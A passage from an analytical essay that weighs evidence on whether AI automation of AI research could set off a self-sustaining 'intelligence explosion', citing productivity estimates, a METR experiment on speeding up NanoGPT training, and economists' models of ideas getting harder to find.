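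Ramez Naam is more sceptical, partly because he thinks OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks show that AI can automate only short pieces of research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply about 1.8 times.

Different assumptions about productivity could account for most of that gap. With r = 1, a twofold productivity gain over 16 points would mean the loop had to be 3.6 times as strong. If labour made up only half of research effort, the loop would have to be about seven times as strong, which is within Naam's range. His reading of OpenAI's data is good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone, but AI that completes only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time.

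A direct experiment gives the sceptics some support. Cunningham and other METR researchers compared people and AI agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. If AI systems mostly find the easy improvements, running more of them adds little. But the agents' results come from a single run on one task, and better models may find improvements that these agents missed.

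*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* recounts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. He expects persistence and a large supply of easy discoveries to bring similar gains in AI research. The comparison is useful for ideas that a computer can check with little computation, but weaker for ideas that need a large training run, because testing a mathematical proof doesn't require a data centre.

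The same article reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models. Even if that is right, a loop about half as strong as needed to sustain itself could produce progress at twice the old rate. The article also discusses the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude from their model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since ideas get harder to find at any positive β, including the β of 1/3 that gives an r of 3.

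Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to *Iron Makes Iron*, the company told prospective investors in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, which implies that it did not think it had yet.
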